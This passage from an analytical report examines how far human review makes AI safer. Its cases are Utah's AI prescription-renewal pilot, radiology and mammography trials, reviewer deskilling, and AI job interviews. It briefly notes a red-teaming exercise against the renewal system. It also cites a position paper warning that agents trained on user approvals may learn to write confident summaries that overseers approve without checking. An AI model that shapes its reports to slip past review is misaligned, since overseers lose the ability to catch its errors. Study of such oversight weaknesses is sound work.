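3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
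4. The AI interviews the patient. It confirms the drug and dose, then asks what condition the drug treats, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health, including any laboratory tests that were due.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

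The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can't renew controlled substances, such as opioids, which the law restricts because people misuse them. It is also limited to a list of about 190 common drugs, which ranges from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants, steroids and the blood thinner apixaban. The state has since removed the headache medicine butalbital and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list.

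### Three phases of physician review

Under the agreement as signed, physicians withdraw step by step.

| Phase | What a physician reviews | Who sees a renewal before the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician and a pharmacist |
| 2: the next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | A pharmacist |
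| 3: all later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | A pharmacist |

The state later tightened the first threshold. Each group of drugs now stays in phase one until pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to phase two. Under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly wanted blood-pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. The signed agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum agreement rate.

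In phase one, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle confirmed in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". Many headlines nevertheless described phase three as if it had already begun. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor", and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* used the phrase "without human oversight".

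So phase one does not run without humans. In phases two and three, no person approves the AI's decision to prescribe, but a pharmacist still handles the renewal before the patient receives any medication. This check is less thorough than a physician's. A pharmacist may well spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but has not interviewed the patient and may never have met them.

Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have announced a move to phase two. The original term ended in October 2026 and did not renew automatically. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme going after criticism in the spring.

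### The first five months

The main evidence before the launch was Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, so this says little about whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years. The first data on renewals came in May 2026. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly like this:

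- The AI recommended renewal in 72. The first physician to review them agreed in about 66 (91% of the 72) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six or seven.
- A second physician looked at those six or seven and thought renewal was appropriate in about four. That brings the share approved by one physician or the other to 97%, and leaves about two that neither approved.
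- The AI escalated the remaining 28 to a physician. Reviewers agreed with about 19 of these escalations (69%) and judged about nine overcautious (31%).

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls these results "very reasonable". They are not alarming, but the 97% comes from a favorable way of counting. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If renewal had required both physicians to agree, the rate would have been at most 91%. The difference matters because, in newer pilots where AI can start a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that threshold at 97%, but not if both physicians had to agree.

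Physicians also disagree with each other, so nobody should expect them to agree with the AI 100% of the time. Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. For borderline cases, the rate of agreement between physicians is a sensible standard for the AI to meet.

But agreement is not accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, they were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, and they relied on the information it had gathered. Suppose a patient has fainted twice since starting a blood-pressure drug, and the AI's questions fail to bring this out. The file looks clean, the AI recommends renewal and the physician agrees. The case then counts as a success. Measuring accuracy would require physicians to take their own history without seeing the AI's answer, or researchers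 to follow the patients for months. (Whether a physician's review improves on an AI's judgement at all is a separate matter, and there is much better evidence on it from medical imaging.)

The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, but no results seem to be public yet. Its slides describe "third-party validation of reported data". If the evaluators only recheck Doctronic's counts, they can confirm that physicians agreed 91% of the time, but not that the physicians were right.

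Doctronic's other founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overcautious. The state welcomes caution in a new system and wrote in its data sheet that it wasn't rushing to make this one less cautious. That seems wise, because a less cautious system would approve cases that now go to a physician, and the 91% doesn't cover those. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it adjusted an automated judge on older agents and then used it on newer ones.

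### What 250 safe renewals would prove

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The more cases the pilot had handled by then, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose the true rate of serious harm is p per renewal, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that n renewals all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

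(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". After 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 1,200 people. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 250 cases can't establish that. The first two phases of the agreement, as signed, cover 1,250 patients. If one renewal for each caused no serious harm, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

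The ceiling is much higher for any single drug. If only five of the 250 renewals were for apixaban, a perfect record on those five would be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 45% (from the exact formula, since the shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers). The state now counts 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, which matters because the 1.2% ceiling then applies to each group separately. A group may still include too few renewals of a rarely used drug to show whether that drug is being renewed safely.

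A perfect record in phase one also reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. When a physician stops a dangerous renewal, the patient isn't harmed, so the AI's mistake never appears in the incident count. Counting the AI's serious mistakes before anyone corrected them would be more informative. Doctronic has done something close to this by rating the risk in cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI, and it rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate". The rule of three applies to that result too, but only if the physicians noticed every serious mistake.

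In phase three, evidence would accumulate slowly. Physicians would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error to bring the upper bound on the serious error rate down to one in 10,000. If they review 5–10% of renewals, the AI will have handled 300,000 to 600,000 by then.

### The board's demand and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Their main objection was that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

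The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that officials could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, because the pilot is designed to remove the safeguard the officials relied on. The state did respond to the complaint about consultation by setting up a working group with the board, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

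The dispute affected the state's next approvals. In October Utah launched three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. One company, August AI, will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Another, Nolla Health, goes further and lets AI diagnose acne and choose among eight creams and gels to treat it. According to HealthDay, a physician reviews Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and after the fact each week for the next 400, then checks at least 10% a month. Nolla met the board before it got permission, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

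### What patients might gain

Doctronic's case for the pilot starts with the harm patients already suffer because ordinary care is hard to get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI renewal could take minutes.

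Faster renewals wouldn't prevent most of those deaths, though. People also stop taking drugs because they can't afford them, dislike the side effects or forget. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost. The relevant patients are those who would have gone without a drug but now have it, and nobody has counted them. The state planned to measure most benefits in later phases. At three months it had only anecdotes, which were about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

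No published data support Oskowitz's claim, which Becker's reported at the launch, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor." The physician Robert Wachter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the pilot would produce valuable evidence. But he also said that somewhere people would trust medical AI too early, and that some patients would probably die as a result.

Patients may also try to deceive the system. In a red-teaming exercise, outsiders attacked it to find its weaknesses and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, which the state described in general terms. Officials concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper did much worse with dishonest customers than with honest ones, but Doctronic has an advantage the shop lacked, because excluding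 controlled drugs removes most of what a dishonest patient would want. The AI therefore doesn't have to be good at detecting lies told to get those drugs.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet the company had taken out malpractice insurance that held its AI to the same standard as a physician. Its agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but a court would have had to decide what legal effect the disclaimers had. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract as unclear on this point, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

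In May the state's AI office largely agreed with the critics. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed to delete the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money. A patient in Utah is therefore better protected than a customer who buys StrongDM's unreviewed software.

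Professional responsibility is less clear. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the state assures the public in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing authority promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician solely for being the named prescriber, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The named physician may have read the file in phase one, but in phase three could be someone who has never seen the case and whom the licensing authority has agreed not to discipline for that. The patient could still sue the company, but the physician's name would add very little accountability.

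### How much of a renewal is routine?

Doctronic's proposal calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", while the board regards each one as a clinical decision. Each description fits part of the work. Matching a name to a label, comparing doses and looking up known drug interactions follow explicit rules, and an ordinary program could do much of this. The non-routine part is noticing that something has changed.

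Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Language models can attempt that judgment, and Doctronic's AI can pass a doubtful answer to a physician. The published figures don't measure how well it judges symptoms or how well it picks which answers to pass on.

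A change in a patient's health is harder to catch when the patient doesn't mention it. Suppose a woman takes sertraline, an antidepressant on Doctronic's list, and a specialist has since diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with that condition. Surescripts shows that she has collected her tablets on time, so unless the diagnosis comes up in the interview, her renewal looks like any other. A full health record would contain the diagnosis, along with test results, blood-pressure readings and any note that a doctor had told her to stop taking a drug. A physician with only the Surescripts record and the interview could miss the diagnosis too, so the AI's limited information is at least as much of a problem as its reasoning.

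The state's AI office acknowledges this gap but points out that ordinary practice has it too. Clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already allows pharmacists to supply an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and changes over time matter most in long-term illness.

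It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment, but decided that this would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record their reasons if they decline. It argued in part that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the same memorandum calls for up-to-date laboratory results before renewals of certain blood thinners and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

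The proposed rules for riskier drugs are more convincing. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the AI would refer the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician would review the treatment twice a year after that.

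These rules replace part of the non-routine task with routine ones, much as cash machines took over work from bank tellers without having to recognise signatures. They work for changes that somebody thought to ask about. To catch other changes, patients still depend on seeing a clinician from time to time, and easier renewals could make those visits rarer. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to call patients in and check their health more generally. Doctronic's patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but the agreement leaves the limit for each drug to "the accepted standard of care" instead of giving a number.

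## Medical images: does a human reviewer help?

Many people assume that a doctor working with an AI will do better than either would alone, because the AI should catch what a tired doctor overlooks and the doctor the AI's stranger mistakes. Medical imaging is a good place to test this because researchers can show the same scan to doctors with and without the AI's opinion, then compare their answers with an expert panel's or with what later happened to the patient. Nobody has done this for Utah's prescription reviewers.

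### An accurate AI that did not help radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when radiologists work with an AI instead of being replaced by it. The paper goes back to 2023 and the AI to 2019, so the experiment no longer shows what current AI can do, but it still explains well why good advice can fail to help.

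The team recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI gave a probability for each condition, such as a 30% chance of an abnormality around the heart. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team used the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer.

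By itself, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, cut the radiologists' average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

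Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. In simplified form, their model of how a doctor uses the AI is:

log(odds with the AI) = log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A doctor who gives this evidence its proper weight has b = 1. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight, whereas automation bias would have put b above 1. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment, also underweighted the AI's advice. A doctor who made only this mistake would still do better with the AI than without it, because her estimate would move in the right direction but not far enough.

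The harm comes from treating the AI as an independent opinion. The AI reads the same X-ray as the radiologist, so part of what it reports is something she has already seen. Suppose she notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, but it mostly reflects the same shadow. Given what she already knows, the prediction should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 4, or 27%. If she treats the AI as independent but gives it half the weight an independent opinion deserves (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4 and gets 2 to 4, or 33%. If she orders a follow-up whenever the chance exceeds 30%, she will order one that the evidence doesn't justify and that she wouldn't have ordered without the AI.

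Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each case. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the radiologist with the AI's help. That would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's assessment with their own correctly.

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, put more of the blame on the tool. Its developers designed it to read scans like a radiologist, and it gave doctors few clues about when to trust it. They argue that a tool meant for collaboration should let a doctor find out why its reading differs from hers. They also write that the doctors' accuracy declined, but the 2026 version of the experiment shows no significant average change.

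### What hundreds of other experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

In decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, a person and an AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did 0.19 better. The experiments included few creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks a person can supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the AI.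 In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two answers.

It mattered even more who was better alone. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

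People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not. Their participation made the AI's answers worse.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors.

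The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People improved more when the AI explained its answers, which fits Autor and Manyika's argument, although the 2024 analysis found no such benefit. Both 2026 findings are correlations across very different studies.

AI has helped doctors with some tasks but not others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a trial of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. Sánchez's explanation is that a doctor can quickly check a spot that the AI marks on the screen, whereas checking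 a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's ordinary breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which scans need both. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90% of these scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

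*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the follow-up of the women for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers.

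| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5%. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did.

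The extra detection is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening would presumably have found some of the others in a later round, and finding those sooner may help. But some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

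MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most scans. It doesn't establish whether the remaining reader is necessary, because the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. Unlike in Agarwal's experiment, the AI not only advised the radiologists but also selected which scans got more of their attention. This is a division of labour, which was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

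Screening programmes elsewhere report similar improvements. After Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither programme randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so this evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's.

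### Scans that no radiologist reads

Two European companies now offer systems that can report some scans without a radiologist. Oxipit has sold ChestLink, which reports healthy chest X-rays, since 2022 and gives its sensitivity as 99.9% (Oxipit, 2026). At that rate, it would wrongly clear about one in 1,000 abnormal X-rays. In September 2026 Vara, a company in Berlin, announced that its software could also report screening mammograms without a radiologist if it classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still has to read each of the remaining mammograms.

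Both systems have CE certification, which allows their makers to sell them in the European Union. For medical devices of this risk class, the certificate comes from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Certification doesn't oblige anyone to use the systems. Vara acknowledges that any rollout depends on national guidelines and each country's readiness.

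Products that look for disease usually still have a doctor check the results. a2z Radiology AI received a certificate of the same class in November 2026 for software that detects 182 kinds of finding in CT scans and helps draft the report, but a physician must still review the whole scan. In the United States, Aidoc (2026) is developing software that drafts chest X-ray reports for a clinician to approve. The Food and Drug Administration has given the software a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Outside radiology, an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease met the agency's targets in a trial of 900 people, according to Sánchez. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist checking its results.

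Healthy scans are an obvious place to start because there are so many of them. In MASAI's control group, more than 99% of the women had no cancer diagnosed at screening or during follow-up. But a wrong "normal" is the hardest error to notice. A radiologist can correct the AI when it flags a healthy scan, but nobody looks again at a scan it clears, so the first sign of a missed tumour may be a lump a year later.

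Vara's answer is a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment and daily performance signals, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. This could catch a faulty scanner or a sudden jump in the share of scans that the AI clears. It can't count missed cancers as they happen, because these take months or years to appear. Vara also cites PRAIM, but that study is only indirect evidence of what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram. The German programme requires two radiologists to read each one, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A programme that adopts autonomous reading could learn of problems sooner if radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

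### How reviewers lose attention and skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The better an automatic system works, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the crew to fly by hand. The pilots had little recent experience of doing so. The many warnings confused them, and they stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and it crashed.

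A doctor who reviews an AI's work can stop paying close attention long before her skills decline. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's health was at stake.

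Doctors can also be misled when the AI marks nothing. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the result holds in practice, using the AI makes reviewers less reliable on the cases for which a hospital needs them. Training may not prevent this. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice.

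Agarwal's radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight. This may be because they saw probabilities, whereas Dratsch's saw definite answers from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. In both experiments, the doctors had trouble telling good advice from bad, so they could trust the AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

Trust also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking so carefully.

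### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

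Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational and compared different patients before and after AI was introduced. The later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and had too few examinations to judge each doctor separately. The later group did contain more men, but men tend to have more adenomas, so this difference can't explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas or cancers found did not change significantly.

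A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period in which they used AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
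| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The study can't rule out a small loss of skill. It also left out polyps under 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the Norwegian doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny growths without this affecting the result. Together, the two studies make a large and general loss of skill within months look unlikely. They don't cover doctors who work with AI for ten years or train with it from the start.

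### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. An agent asks for permission so often that its user starts to approve requests without reading them, and it produces plans and actions faster than anyone can follow. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

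They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

- **Slow the reviewer down at important moments.** She records her own judgement before she sees the agent's, or verifies a step explicitly before the agent takes it.
- **Ask for fewer decisions.** The agent works within set limits, submits a whole unit of work at once, and leaves mechanical checks to software.
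- **Test the reviewer.** Supervisors plant known errors, called canaries, and count how many she catches.
- **Protect her skill and attention.** She regularly does the work without AI, takes breaks and rotates between tasks.
- **Give her a reason to object.** She doesn't benefit from approving the work, and nobody judges her by how much she approves.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its claim about attention fits the mammography studies well, but its claim about lasting loss of skill goes further than the colonoscopy evidence supports, particularly after the Norwegian trial. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine, whereas with an agent they authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but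 it doesn't rule out adaptation.

The remedies also need testing. In one version of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists gave their own assessment before they saw the AI's, but this made no detectable difference to the quality of their diagnoses. Recording a judgement first may stop a doctor from copying the AI, but it doesn't teach her that the AI's assessment is based on the same shadow she saw. Canaries, or planted errors, seem more promising because they measure the reviewer's performance directly. With the lung scans, they could have shown whether radiologists were rejecting fewer findings because they had learned when to trust the AI or because they had become careless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

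### When a reviewer adds safety

A reviewer adds safety when she knows something the AI doesn't and has the time to use it. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient had surgery last week can take that into account when interpreting a shadow on an X-ray. She also adds safety if she is good enough at the task to recognise the AI's mistakes, as the people identifying birds were. It helps if the process saves her attention for the scans that need it, as MASAI's did.

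A reviewer offers little more than reassurance when she has the same image as the AI, reads it less accurately, sees the AI's answer first and almost never sees it make a mistake. If she overturns more correct answers than wrong ones, patients would be better off without the review, even though a doctor's name on the report may make them feel safer. A hospital can test its reviewers by mixing scans with known diagnoses into their ordinary workload, some with a wrong AI answer and some with a right one. If reviewers catch few of the wrong answers, the hospital should not count their approval as a safeguard.

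## Job interviews conducted by AI

Swedish mammography screening worked well when AI and radiologists handled different parts of the job. Some employers now divide hiring similarly, with an AI interviewing applicants and a person deciding whom to hire. Interviewing seems an odd task to automate, because an interviewer has to put nervous applicants at ease, follow up on vague answers and notice omissions. Maurer (2026) writes in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* that many would consider it the most human part of recruiting.

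### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. About 40,100 of these were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, 13,600 to a human interviewer and 13,400 to a choice between the two.

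Hiring then went through three steps:

1. The applicant has an interview of 10 to 20 minutes, usually by telephone. The AI and the human recruiters follow the same guide, which has up to 14 topics, and can ask their own follow-up questions. The AI says at the start that it is an AI and that a person will make the decision.
2. The applicant takes a standard test of English and analytical skills.
3. A recruiter goes through the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decides whether to make an offer.

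The AI conducts the interview alone, but a human recruiter approves or rejects each applicant who completes it.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, the AI interviewer raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% had predicted more offers.

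Jabarian and Henkel's counts show no sign that recruiters made more offers because they lowered their standards. They could have done so, since they knew who had conducted each interview and gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores than their own (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3). But then the extra hires should have been weaker and left sooner, and in both groups 82% of the people who started the job were still there a month later. A revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the hires were no less productive.

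Among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be retained. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* makes the common mistake of applying this figure only to people who started work. The same counts show that the AI group's higher retention comes from more people starting, not from new staff staying longer.

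The researchers registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company.

### Why the AI may interview better

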